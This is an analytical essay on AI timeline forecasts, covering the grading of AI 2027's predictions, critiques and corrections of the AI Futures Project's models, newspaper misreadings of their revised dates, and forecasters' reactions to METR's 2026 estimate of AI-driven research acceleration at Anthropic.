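*AI 2027* included numbers for many stages of its scenario, so its writers could check them as the dates passed. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated how fast each quantity was moving compared with the scenario. For example, a quantity that takes nine months to make a gain the scenario expected in six is moving at 0.67 times the predicted pace.

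They graded 15 predictions, seven of which concerned computing power. To keep those seven from dominating, they combined the results within each category and then across categories, which put progress at 58% to 66% of the predicted pace, or roughly 65%. Combining all 15 directly gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the lower figure because most of their uncertainty is about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power. That reason is sound, but the choice shifted the result by 10 to 20 points, a large effect for a decision about averaging.

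The results varied widely by category:

- **Software tests.** The scenario had the best SWE-bench Verified score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, and it reached 74.5%.
- **Revenue.** OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- **Valuation.** OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario.
- **Time horizon.** Progress was at 1.04 times the pace of a model run consistent with the scenario, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the original graph, which contained an error.
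- **Coding uplift.** Progress was far behind, mainly because the writers had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping when the scenario began.

Lifland and Kokotajlo used the result to make a forecast. In the scenario, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence begins 21 months after publication and runs through 2027. At 65% of the pace, those 21 months become 32, and the takeoff runs from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moves it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The first estimate assumes that progress stays at 65% of the scenario's pace, even during the takeoff, which no one has observed.

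The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data center construction. By the same grading, progress on uplift, which the blog considered the most important part of the forecast, was only 17%. Kokotajlo replied that uplift had risen about as steeply as expected from a lower starting point, so the 17% does not mean that it had grown at 17% of the predicted speed. Lifland added that uplift is an educated guess, because nobody can observe it directly. Kokotajlo's reply answers the objection about speed, but the scenario still set the starting level too high for uplift, which drives its later chapters.

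The evidence on uplift is also poor. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's site cited user reports of speedups from one Anthropic model that ranged from 30% to 700%. A commenter on Second Thoughts objected more broadly that *AI 2027* tells two stories, one of ordinary progress until early 2027 and one of a sudden leap. Accurate predictions about the ordinary part are weak evidence for the leap, though they do rule out some futures in which it could not happen on schedule, such as one where progress stalls in 2025.

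By July 2026 new data had raised the preliminary estimate to 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at roughly 70–90%, depending on the metrics and the averaging method. They had dropped older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so part of the rise may come from this change. Revenue had overtaken the scenario, which had the leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion, according to Todd. In November, after METR's new estimate of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, Lifland and colleagues put the AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario.

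Some of the scenario's qualitative predictions failed. China had not consolidated its AI projects and, in the group's view, the leading American companies had not achieved the predicted protection against security threats. The top American company's lead over its nearest rival was also shorter than the predicted three to nine months. The writers graded their own predictions, so outside graders would make the exercise more convincing, although they published every prediction and its resolution in a spreadsheet.

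### From benchmarks to arrival dates

The AI Futures Project's best guess is that extending quantitative trends has a better record than intuition alone, and the tournament supports this. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, is a partial counterexample. He wrote it almost entirely from intuition and thinks it has held up well, though he has acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared. But one successful scenario is weak evidence about intuition in general, especially when its success is part of why people remember the forecaster.

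For test scores and revenue, most of the large forecasting errors since 2021 have been underestimates. A forecaster whose estimates come from general impressions of AI should therefore raise them. A timeline model may not need the same correction, because if its inputs already follow the faster trend since 2024, moving its output earlier would count that trend twice. *AI 2027*, the most aggressive forecast described here, mostly overestimated progress in its first year.

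Accurate benchmark forecasts have so far revealed little about who is right about general AI. In the tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with views on long-run risks. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. One reason, according to Epoch AI, is that Lifland, whose median at the time was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades, disagree less about how fast benchmark scores will rise than about what high scores imply for real work. Lifland expects some evidence on that question before general AI arrives, but thinks people will have to look for it carefully.

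In spring 2026, the median expert on the panel gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that general AI exists, with a median date of 2050 if that happens. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen moves the median to the late 2050s, assuming that probability rises evenly between 2050 and the experts' 75% date of 2065. The same experts had just forecast a time horizon for December that AI nearly reached in May. An expert who expected general AI around 2050 because she thought AI would be slow to manage long tasks now has a reason to choose an earlier date. If she chose 2050 because she doubts that success on test tasks carries over to whole jobs, the surprise should change her date much less.

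## AI 2027: the model's dates, the authors' dates and the title

The hardest question for the timeline model that accompanied *AI 2027* in April 2025 was also whether success on test tasks carries over to whole jobs. Lifland and Jurkovic, with forecasters from FutureSearch, used two methods to forecast when the Superhuman Coder (SC) would arrive. One extends METR's time-horizon trend and allows for the tests' shortcomings by requiring a very long horizon. The other starts from a benchmark and adds up the time developers will need to reach each ability that the benchmark does not test.

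### Extending the time-horizon trend

Lifland's median requirement is a time horizon of ten years of working time. The time-horizon trend alone would reach that in 73 months if it keeps its pace, or in 37 months if it accelerates.

The model then adds about 4 months for making the AI fast and cheap enough to count as an SC. It subtracts about 1 month because companies have better systems in-house than their released ones. The largest adjustment shortens the wait because AI speeds up AI research. The model uses a progress multiplier, the factor by which AI speeds up improvements in algorithms. The multiplier starts at about 1.1 and, in Lifland's median estimate, reaches 8.5 when the SC arrives. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that better algorithms account for half of AI progress and more computing power for half, so a multiplier of 8.5 makes overall progress 4.75 times as fast.

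With Lifland's median inputs, the speedup in the April 2025 code shortens the wait for the SC from about 76 months to 40 on the steady trend, so it would arrive in mid-2028. On the accelerating trend, the wait falls from about 40 months to 20, and the SC would arrive in late 2026. The full simulation, which sampled inputs from their whole ranges and gave a 10% weight to a slowing trend, had a median arrival date of August 2027.

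### Adding up the gaps

The benchmarks-and-gaps method begins with RE-Bench, METR's set of machine learning research tasks. The best AI system scored about 0.6 in April 2025. Lifland and Jurkovic considered the benchmark saturated at 1.5, their estimate of what the best human could average. They fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, assumed it would level off near 2, and got a saturation date in 2026. None of the forecasters used that date directly. Lifland and FutureSearch gave an 80% range from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's range ended in November 2026.

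An AI that saturates RE-Bench may still be far from replacing an engineer, because the tasks are self-contained and the AI can check its score at any time. The forecasters therefore estimated the size of seven further gaps and assumed developers would cross them one after another. The table gives their median estimates, in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

| What the AI must still learn to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
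|---|---|---|---|
| Finish projects that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Work in codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work from a vague description, without automatic tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Handle several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Do the specialized work of a leading AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Run fast and cheaply enough to count as an SC | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
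| Anything missing from this list | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

FutureSearch's sum is 75% larger than Lifland's, although both used the same list. They disagreed most about working without automatic tests. FutureSearch pointed out that AI agents on RE-Bench checked their scores 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked theirs about 3 times. Agents that depend so heavily on quick feedback may do much worse when nobody can score their work.

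Lifland gave this method more weight than the time-horizon one because it explicitly treats the differences between tests and real work. One objection in *Comments on AI 2027* is that such lists of gaps have a poor record, because people keep discovering new gaps after AI has crossed the old ones. According to a reply there, it was usually clearer with earlier benchmarks that solving them would fall far short of superhuman coding. The last gap in the table is meant to cover such surprises, but it is only 13% of Lifland's sum. If the objection is right, that allowance is too small and his date is too early.

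### The dates side by side

The table shows each forecaster's median year for the SC under each method, then their all-things-considered median. The 80% ranges are in parentheses.

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon method | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2027 (2025–2033) | – |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
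| All things considered | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, had a median of 2028 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means roughly TED-AI. Lifland's median for that milestone was 2031. In the scenario, the SC arrives in March 2027 and superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, arrives in December 2027. The year in the title was therefore earlier than the final median of every forecaster involved.

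All three sets of forecasters overrode the model in the same direction, by one to three years. But most of the judgment in the forecast went into the choice of inputs. In the benchmarks-and-gaps method, replacing Jurkovic's inputs with FutureSearch's moves the median by five years.

FutureSearch moved its date about a year later because, according to *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, governments might intervene, China might invade Taiwan, a leading company might stumble, and companies might not make superhuman coding their top priority. The model excluded the first two by assumption, so adjusting for them does not count anything twice.

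Lifland's reasons were more general. According to the AI Futures Project, he thought that the model might be conceptually flawed or leave out important factors, and that other models and rules of thumb mostly gave later dates. Only the second reason could justify a later median by itself.

Corrections to the model soon supported Lifland's override. In May 2025 he revised both methods after suggestions from a reader, Peter Johnson. The most important change accounted for diminishing returns, meaning that each further improvement in algorithms takes more research effort. The time-horizon method's median moved from August 2027 to February 2029, and the benchmarks-and-gaps method's median moved from December 2028 to March 2030. Nobody knows yet whether 2030 is right, but the override had allowed for roughly as much error as these corrections removed.

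In July he moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033, citing the corrections and evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. He may have double counted some of the corrections. His April date already allowed for mistakes in the model, so finding some was a reason to move his own date less than the model's dates had moved. But finding several mistakes in a month could reasonably make him expect more. He did not record how many months he had added for possible mistakes, so outsiders cannot tell how much he counted twice.

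### How 2027 got into the title

Work on the scenario began more than a year before the model was finished. Lifland told AXRP that he wrote the first draft in early 2024 and set it in 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's median for AGI. Kokotajlo thought AI systems were already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps. Companies had done little training on such tasks, and he thought a few more tenfold increases in that training might be enough. He also could not find a benchmark on which AI would reach the top score later than 2027 if the trend continued. METR had not yet published its time-horizon measurements, so the date rested mostly on intuition and rough extrapolation.

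Lifland's own AGI median at the time was 2038. The table shows how the two forecasts changed, using dates that the AI Futures Project collected from old posts and surveys.

| | Kokotajlo's AGI median | Lifland's AGI median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, first draft | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |

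Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians were 11 years apart when drafting began and only three years apart at publication, partly because they worked on the model together. Lifland shortened his timeline after early versions of the model gave earlier dates than he had expected. In February 2025 the benchmarks-and-gaps argument persuaded Kokotajlo to move his forecast from 2027 to 2028, though he suspected that a slowdown in one kind of AI training had already made him receptive to it. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if they had reached similar dates separately.

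Kokotajlo moved his date two months before publication. The authors had written the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. Lifland told AXRP that they could easily change the figures for computing power, but that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a great deal of work. They kept 2027, and the timeline forecast mainly explained why they found that year plausible. Kokotajlo has said that they would have rewritten the scenario if the model had made 2027 look implausible.

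The published scenario disclosed the difference. Kokotajlo and colleagues called it their "best guess" on the front page and explained in the first footnote that their median for AGI was somewhat later: "This scenario depicts something like our mode." On November 22, 2025, they added a paragraph to the page itself, saying that they did not know when AGI would arrive, that "2027 was our modal (most likely) year at the time of publication", and that their medians had been somewhat later.

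The model's results are broadly consistent with that description. With Lifland's inputs, the most likely year for the SC was 2026 in the time-horizon method and 2027 in the other. After the May corrections, it was 2027 in the time-horizon method, while 2027 and 2028 were about equally likely in the other. The corrections moved the medians by 15 to 18 months but barely weakened the case for calling 2027 the mode. A scenario's year, if based on the mode, can therefore stay the same even when the underlying forecast moves much later.

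Lifland told AXRP that the title led more people than he had expected to focus on timelines. He thought many of them had rightly concluded that AGI could come soon, but some fixed on 2027 exactly, and others were annoyed to learn that 2027 was not the authors' median.

### titotal's critique of the model

In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the model, concentrating on the time-horizon method. The authors replied briefly at the time and at length that December, in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They disagreed with most of the critique but paid titotal and Johnson $500 each for finding mistakes, as they had offered to do for anyone.

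Most of titotal's criticism was of the accelerating curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. This curve had a 45% weight in Lifland's version of the model, and its horizon becomes infinite after a fixed time. According to titotal, Lifland and Jurkovic had given little reason to choose it over many other curves that also grow faster than an exponential.

The AI Futures Project conceded that its original reasoning was underdeveloped, then offered two better arguments. First, METR measures a task's length by the time people need to complete it, so an AI that beat people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. A trend can reach infinity by a given date only if it eventually rises faster than an exponential. Second, doublings of the time horizon should get easier because very long tasks depend mostly on planning, breaking work into parts and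 correcting mistakes, and these skills carry over from one long task to another.

These are good reasons to expect acceleration at some point, but they do not show that it had begun by 2025 or that 10% was the right rate. AXRP's interviewer asked Lifland why the curve should reach infinity in 2027 and not, say, 2053. Lifland said the method's two biggest limitations were that the curve's shape is hard to set and that people disagree wildly about what horizon a superhuman coder needs.

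He later tried to estimate the rate from his own sense of how hard different tasks are, without looking at what his answers implied for the model. His comparison of tasks that take hours with tasks that take weeks implied that each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last, while his comparison of weeks with years implied about 30%. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and AI's help with research is ignored, the horizon becomes infinite after 64 months at 7%, 45 months at 10% and only 15 months at 30%. Although the curve started from measured data, readers should therefore have treated its dates as a judgment about one uncertain number.

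**The starting point.** If the curve is right, changing today's time horizon has almost no effect on the date. The time until the horizon becomes infinite is

*T* / (1 − *d*)

where *T* is the current doubling time and *d* is the length of each doubling as a share of the one before. The model's central inputs give the same 45-month limit whether AI can now do tasks of 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. To titotal this looked like a sign that something was wrong.

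The authors replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because doublings get easier as AI gets better at long tasks. Their example was a horizon of one millisecond, about 20 doublings below 15 minutes. For the doubling time to be 4.5 months when the horizon reaches 15 minutes, it would have to start at about 36 months, and the curve would take about 30 years to become infinite. This answers the objection logically, but it also means that the model's date depends on *T* and *d* being right for AI's current ability, and the data provided very little evidence about *d*.

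A model of how AI progress works should give sensible results when run backward from the present, and titotal found that AI 2027's did not. Its progress multiplier fell below 1 for earlier years, which would mean that AI had once slowed research down. Its accelerating curve also fitted METR's past measurements badly.

Both problems came largely from a coding error. Lifland had meant the extra speed (the multiplier minus 1) to grow by a constant percentage, from 0.1 to 7.5. The code instead applied constant percentage growth to the whole multiplier, from 1.1 to 8.5. This made the multiplier 3.06 instead of 1.87 halfway to the SC, and so overstated how much AI would help in the years before the SC.

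Correcting this error moved the time-horizon method's median about nine months later. It also made the accelerating curve fit the past much better and the steady curve fit it worse. The authors called the good fit largely luck, since they had not tested it before publication, and admitted that such a test would have exposed the error. The test needed no new data, so the error was the strongest reason to give the April model less weight.

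The error also affected the benchmarks-and-gaps method, as Lifland and Jurkovic now note on their page. Both methods used METR's doubling times and gave the same weights to the accelerating and steady curves. Their agreement on dates in the late 2020s was therefore much weaker support for those dates than agreement between two independent models would have been.

Several curves fit METR's few past measurements about equally well, and titotal drew six to show that they lead to very different dates, including never. AI 2027's authors agreed and wrote that the demonstration would have fit on their own blog. The spread of dates is a good reason to widen the distribution, but it does not show whether the median should be earlier or later.

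The authors also withdrew one of their arguments for acceleration. Lifland and Jurkovic had argued that the true trend was speeding up because AI companies had begun to release models sooner after training them. But when these delays shrink, models are released closer together than they were finished, so progress looks faster to the public than it is inside the companies.

In the benchmarks-and-gaps method, the fitted RE-Bench curve only informed the forecasters' ranges, and the authors agreed that they had not made this clear enough. They also conceded faults in how they had joined the RE-Bench forecast to the later gaps. Lifland also found a mistake in his estimate of the time needed to make the AI fast and cheap, the sixth gap in the table. He had used a median of 6.9 months, but a correct calculation gives about 9 months from one data source and 22 months from another.

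Another complaint was that the model was too complicated for so little data. The authors replied that they would have adjusted by intuition for any factor they left out, and that putting the guess in the model is more transparent. This is a fair defense of recording each judgment as an input, but every added part can also contain mistakes. The most serious error titotal found was in the part that estimated AI's help with research.

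### What the corrections did to the forecast

Corrections prompted by Johnson's and titotal's comments, along with a few smaller ones the authors found themselves, moved the time-horizon method's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of an SC by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The authors regard changes of this size as normal in a young field and still consider 30% a serious possibility.

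A reader in April 2025 could have used the mixture formula to allow for the model being wrong. Suppose she had given the model a 60% chance of being adequate and, if it was not, thought there was a 5% chance of an SC by the end of 2027. Her combined forecast would have been 35% (0.6 × 55% + 0.4 × 5%), close to what the model gave after the corrections. She would still have needed to discount the corrected model, because the corrections did not settle whether an AI with long horizons on test tasks can replace engineers. With the same weights, her forecast would have fallen to 20%.

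### A graph that the model did not produce

The *AI 2027* site also showed a graph of AI's time horizon rising to the level of an SC by March 2027. The authors drew this curve separately from the model, though readers could easily mistake it for the model's output. They meant each doubling to take 15% less time than the last, compared with 10% in the model, partly to make up for the curve leaving out AI's help with research. Because of a coding error, the 15% reduction applied each time the logarithm of the horizon doubled instead of each time the horizon doubled. The resulting curve rose faster in 2025 than the model's typical path to an SC in March 2027. Lifland had planned to replace it with a real run of the model but ran out of time before the deadline.

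Soon after publication, Scott Alexander and Kokotajlo pointed to new METR measurements near this curve as support for the forecast, though Kokotajlo added that it was far too early to tell. When titotal objected that the curve was not the model's, the AI Futures Project apologized but argued that the error had made its case look weaker. The model's typical path was lower in 2025, so the same measurements would have been even further ahead of it. That argument is right about the speed of progress, but the dispute was mainly about acceleration, and a faster steady trend would also have fitted the measurements.

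The wider complaint was that the charts, appendices and code made the forecast look more rigorous than it was. The authors answered that they had written on the front page that trends had informed the scenario and that the task was impossible to do precisely. The timeline forecast had no equally clear warning until December 2025, when they added one that begins, "This forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment". They had assumed that people familiar with AI forecasts would already know this, but the scenario was widely shared and many of its readers were not familiar with such forecasts.

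### Whether a flawed model is still useful

In titotal's view, nobody should base important decisions on a model with so little evidence behind it, and people should choose plans that work under extreme uncertainty. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply, accepts the technical criticisms. Its author had independently found the accelerating curve suspicious and set its probability to about zero when trying out the code. But the essay argues that people who ignore a model still act on a forecast, usually an unstated one in which life goes on much as before. Most people do almost nothing to prepare for AI, so those who take the scenario seriously may be closer to a sensible plan than those who dismiss it.

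The essay also questions whether any plan suits every timeline. Someone who wants to influence AI policy might join the current government if AGI is a few years away, but spend a decade building expertise if it is 30 years away. A compromise could work badly in both cases. The essay concedes that people in AI policy might lose a good deal of credibility by acting on a date that proves too early, and that nobody has shown whether acting on one that proves too late would be worse.

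Lifland makes a similar argument with the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot now and pays off over a whole career. That person has to assume something about AGI, even if she refuses to state a probability. The authors think "vibes+modeling" is better than vibes alone.

These arguments show that ignoring forecasts is not a neutral choice, but how much weight a particular model deserves depends on the decision. A government that would begin emergency planning at a 10% chance of an SC by the end of 2027 should have begun under both the original 55% and the corrected 30%. A student who would give up law school only if the chance were above 50% would have given it up under the original figure because of errors in the code. The April model was good enough to show that 2027 deserved attention, but its output needed a large discount for decisions that depended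 on whether an SC by then was more likely than not.

### How newspapers misread the change

At the end of December 2025 the group released a new model, with later dates, and several newspapers reported that the forecast had slipped. The Guardian's headline announced that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for the possible destruction of humanity. The AI Futures Project responded with a list of errors in articles by the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post, the Daily Mirror and Inc:

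- The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that the authors had been confident about 2027.
- The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the old mode with the new model's median-parameter run. The Washington Post also compared it with the new medians in a tweet by Kokotajlo.
- The same four newspapers treated the dates on the new model's website as Kokotajlo's, when the site was showing results from Lifland's inputs.

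These errors made the change look larger than it was. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2028 at publication and December 2030 in January 2026, a delay of about two and a half years if "2028" means the middle of that year. Counting from the middle of 2027 instead makes the delay almost three and a half years. Mistaking Lifland's dates for Kokotajlo's made the change look larger still, because Lifland's median in January 2026 was January 2035, four years later than Kokotajlo's.

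The authors accepted part of the blame, since they had given little prominence to their old medians or their new mode. Reporters found 2027 in the title for the old forecast and a median or median-parameter date for the new one. To compare the same statistic from both forecasts, they would have had to search through footnotes and supplements.

Labels did little to prevent the mistakes. The new model's website stated beside its default results that they came from Lifland's inputs, and the *AI 2027* front page had called 2027 the mode for more than a month when the new model came out. After the articles appeared, the group changed the default to Kokotajlo's inputs, because reporters were likely to attribute whatever they saw there to him. It also published a table listing each forecast's modal year, median and median-parameter date separately.

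## The AI Futures forecasters' adjustments, December 2025 to November 2026

With the model that newspapers misread at the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project also began the fullest public record of overrides in AI forecasting. It published the model's output next to each forecaster's own dates, explained the differences, and revisited the forecasts in April, August and November 2026. Nobody has built an Automated Coder (AC) yet, so it is too early to know who was right, but the record shows how the forecasters adjusted and how their reasons have held up.

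### How the December 2025 model works

The new model uses one set of equations to cover the path from today's AI to superintelligence. It tracks effective compute, the computing power a company uses for training, with better algorithms counted as extra computing power. Effective compute grows as the company buys chips, hires researchers and gets help from its own AI. To decide how much effective compute an AC needs, the forecasters extend METR's time-horizon trend to the horizon they think an AC requires.

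The model's next stage, after coding is automated, covers research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and interpreting the results. The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) arrives when AI's taste matches that of the best human researcher. After that, the pace depends on whether AI's taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. If it does, each doubling of AI's speedup of research takes less time than the last, even without more chips. With Lifland's median inputs, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, but in 38% of his simulations the doublings get faster.

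The new model predicted that the Superhuman Coder would arrive about five years later than the April 2025 time-horizon method did. About two of those years came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can replace programmers. That estimate fell partly because the group fixed errors in the old model. Updated inputs, slower projected growth in chips and staff, and a new term for the computing power used in experiments each added roughly a year. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that these improvements had changed its views more than new evidence had.

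### The overrides of December 2025

With Lifland's inputs, the model's AC median was late 2030 and its 90th percentile was 2062. He moved them to mid-2032 and 2085, partly because training data might run short, whereas the model assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms. This is a specific omission, and correcting it would probably lengthen timelines, though he expected only by "a bit".

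His other reason was that the model probably contained undiscovered mistakes. He had also adjusted for this in April 2025 and was glad he had, because his 2030 median for the Superhuman Coder now looked better to him than the model's December 2028. He adjusted less this time because the group had tested the new model more thoroughly. But undiscovered mistakes can make a date too early or too late, and his evidence that they make it too early came mostly from one earlier model, which he had helped to build.

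Lifland adjusted the next stage in the opposite direction, toward a faster takeoff, which suggests he did not simply prefer later dates. He raised the chance of getting from AC to superintelligence within one year from 26% to 30%, and within three years from 43% to 60%. The model leaves out AI's effect on chip design and production and on the wider economy, and three years is long enough for that to matter. It also leaves out the possibility that companies with abundant AI labor will switch to research that needs fewer experiments. He thought allowing for unknown mistakes would again mean a slower takeoff, but that these omissions mattered more.

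Kokotajlo left his AC median where the model put it, in late 2029, although his intuition was that AC would come sooner. He expected roughly the events of *AI 2027*, delayed by a year or two. He wrote that "probably it is my intuitions that are wrong" and mostly deferred to the model. His unchanged median was the net result of several considerations:

- Caution about the model pushed him toward later dates, as it had Lifland.
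- Private information and his own record of good intuitions pushed him toward earlier ones.
- METR's trend had sped up since 2024, but he suspected a temporary cause. Companies had rapidly scaled up reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and could not keep doing so at that rate.

He did widen the distribution in both directions, giving a 9% chance of very rapid change by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no general AI even by 2050. Theory supports this adjustment when a forecaster distrusts a model but has no strong view about the direction of its errors.

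He wrote that he would revisit the forecast within a few months, once he had more information, and that he expected to move to somewhat earlier dates. This part of his reasoning was inconsistent, because a probability should already include any change the forecaster expects to make. Someone who expects, on average, to raise a 20% chance to 25% next month should say 25% today.

Kokotajlo also listed in advance what would change his mind, which few forecasters do. He would shorten his timelines if benchmark trends kept their pace, or if AI revenue grew fourfold or more in 2026, and lengthen them if revenue only doubled. He wanted good data on coding uplift, and said he might rebuild the model around a reliable trend in it.

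### April and August 2026: moving the inputs

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April Kokotajlo's AC median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Lifland had published mid-2032 in December, so his date had already shifted slightly before this update. The forecasters attributed their new dates almost entirely to changes in the model's inputs. METR had released a new version of its time-horizon measurements, and three new systems had stayed on the faster trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

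Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. A plain exponential roughly shows how much each change mattered. His December median implied a wait of about 48 months, or 8.7 doublings at 5.5 months each. Cutting the required horizon to a third removes 1.6 doublings, and the remaining 7.1 take about 29 months at the new pace, which puts the AC in spring 2028. The lower requirement accounts for about six of the 19 months saved. The full model is more complicated, but these two changes are large enough to explain the shift.

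The forecasters based the faster doubling time on measurements, but they lowered the requirement by judgment, overriding the model through one of its inputs. Lowering the requirement may also count some evidence twice, because the trend already included Opus 4.6's measured time horizon. The change makes sense only if Opus 4.6 was more useful than that horizon would suggest.

In August the group added two other ways to estimate how much effective compute an AC needs, one extending the trend in coding uplift and the other the trend in revenue. Lifland and colleagues liked the uplift method best, because forecasters disagree far less about the uplift an AC would provide than about its time horizon. The method still required judgment, though. The full model's median uplift at the milestone was 32, but Kokotajlo used 20 in the simple formula because companies can use AI for coding in ways that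 are less efficient than human work. With his 5-month doubling time, the lower figure brings the date forward by three and a half months.

For Kokotajlo, the three methods gave similar dates, which the group called a somewhat encouraging sign. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because each method sets only the effective compute that an AC requires. The same equations then project when a company will reach that level, so an error in them would shift all three dates together.

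Each forecaster weighted the three methods and then published a final AC forecast, assuming that companies go as fast as is technically feasible.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters' 10% dates are five months apart, their medians span just over two years, and their 90% dates span 40 years. They largely agreed about the near future but disagreed about how long AC might take if it did not come soon. Someone who would act on a 10% chance could have used any of the three forecasts.

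### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free for the work.

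METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an index combining scores on many benchmarks. Anthropic's version of it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and that it saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

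The report's other main number, the share of the current acceleration due to AI, is a guess. METR thought the share was more than half, perhaps about 80%, but called this substantially uncertain. Its staff would not have been surprised by an overall speedup as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

Readers cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its broad conclusions and disclose where they rested on hidden evidence. It cautioned that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Forecasters outside Anthropic therefore had to decide how far to trust METR's judgment, much as someone using a model decides how far to trust an expert with private information.

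Lifland, Halstead, Kokotajlo and their co-authors read the report as evidence that AI had made Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Counting 80% of the 0.9 gain in METR's benchmark estimate gives almost the same speedup, 1.72. Speeding up progress 1.7-fold takes much more than a 1.7-fold rise in employees' productivity, because faster researchers still share a limited supply of computing power for experiments.

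The forecasters had published their previous forecasts less than three months earlier. Even under Kokotajlo's model distribution, the most aggressive of theirs, a speedup this large by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance.

### Keeping only the simulated futures that fit

The forecasters responded mainly by filtering their simulations. Each run of the AI Futures Model has its own path for AI's effect on research. The forecasters kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 in November 2026, then looked at when the SAR arrived in those runs.

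Filtering applies Bayes' rule to the model's inputs. Combinations of inputs that often produce the observed speedup become more common among the surviving runs, and combinations that never produce it disappear. In the median surviving run, AI's research taste already matched a median researcher's in September 2026. The median SAR date in these runs was February 2027. When the forecasters also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates became later, because most runs that reached 1.7 in November had been accelerating faster than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 over those six months.

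The method can only choose among futures the model can produce. Suppose a model of runners predicts speed from fitness alone, and someone runs an unusually fast lap with the wind behind her. Filtering on the lap time leaves only extremely fit simulated runners, so the model then predicts fast laps on calm days too. If Anthropic's speedup had a cause that the AI Futures Model lacks, the surviving simulations match November for the wrong reason and their later dates are unreliable. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of their model's error but could not reach strong conclusions.

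They therefore compared the filtered model with several simpler methods.

| Method | SAR date | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered AI Futures Model | February 2027 | The model's account of how AI speeds up research is right |
| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 | Progress keeps its recent pace without accelerating |
| Research speedup per point on the benchmark index | July or December 2027 | The gain from each point keeps rising at its recent rate |
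| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 | The company's own chart continues on trend |
| Tom Davidson's simple takeoff model | Some time in 2027 | AI can drive rapid progress through software alone |
| Staff reports of AI's effect on their work | Mid-2028 | The reports are accurate and grow exponentially |

The July date for the index method assumes that AI gave no meaningful help a year earlier, and the December date assumes that employees' reports are accurate. The first method gives the earliest date because it includes both a high level of research taste and further speedup from automation. Several of the others leave out further speedup, so their dates are too late if automation continues to help.

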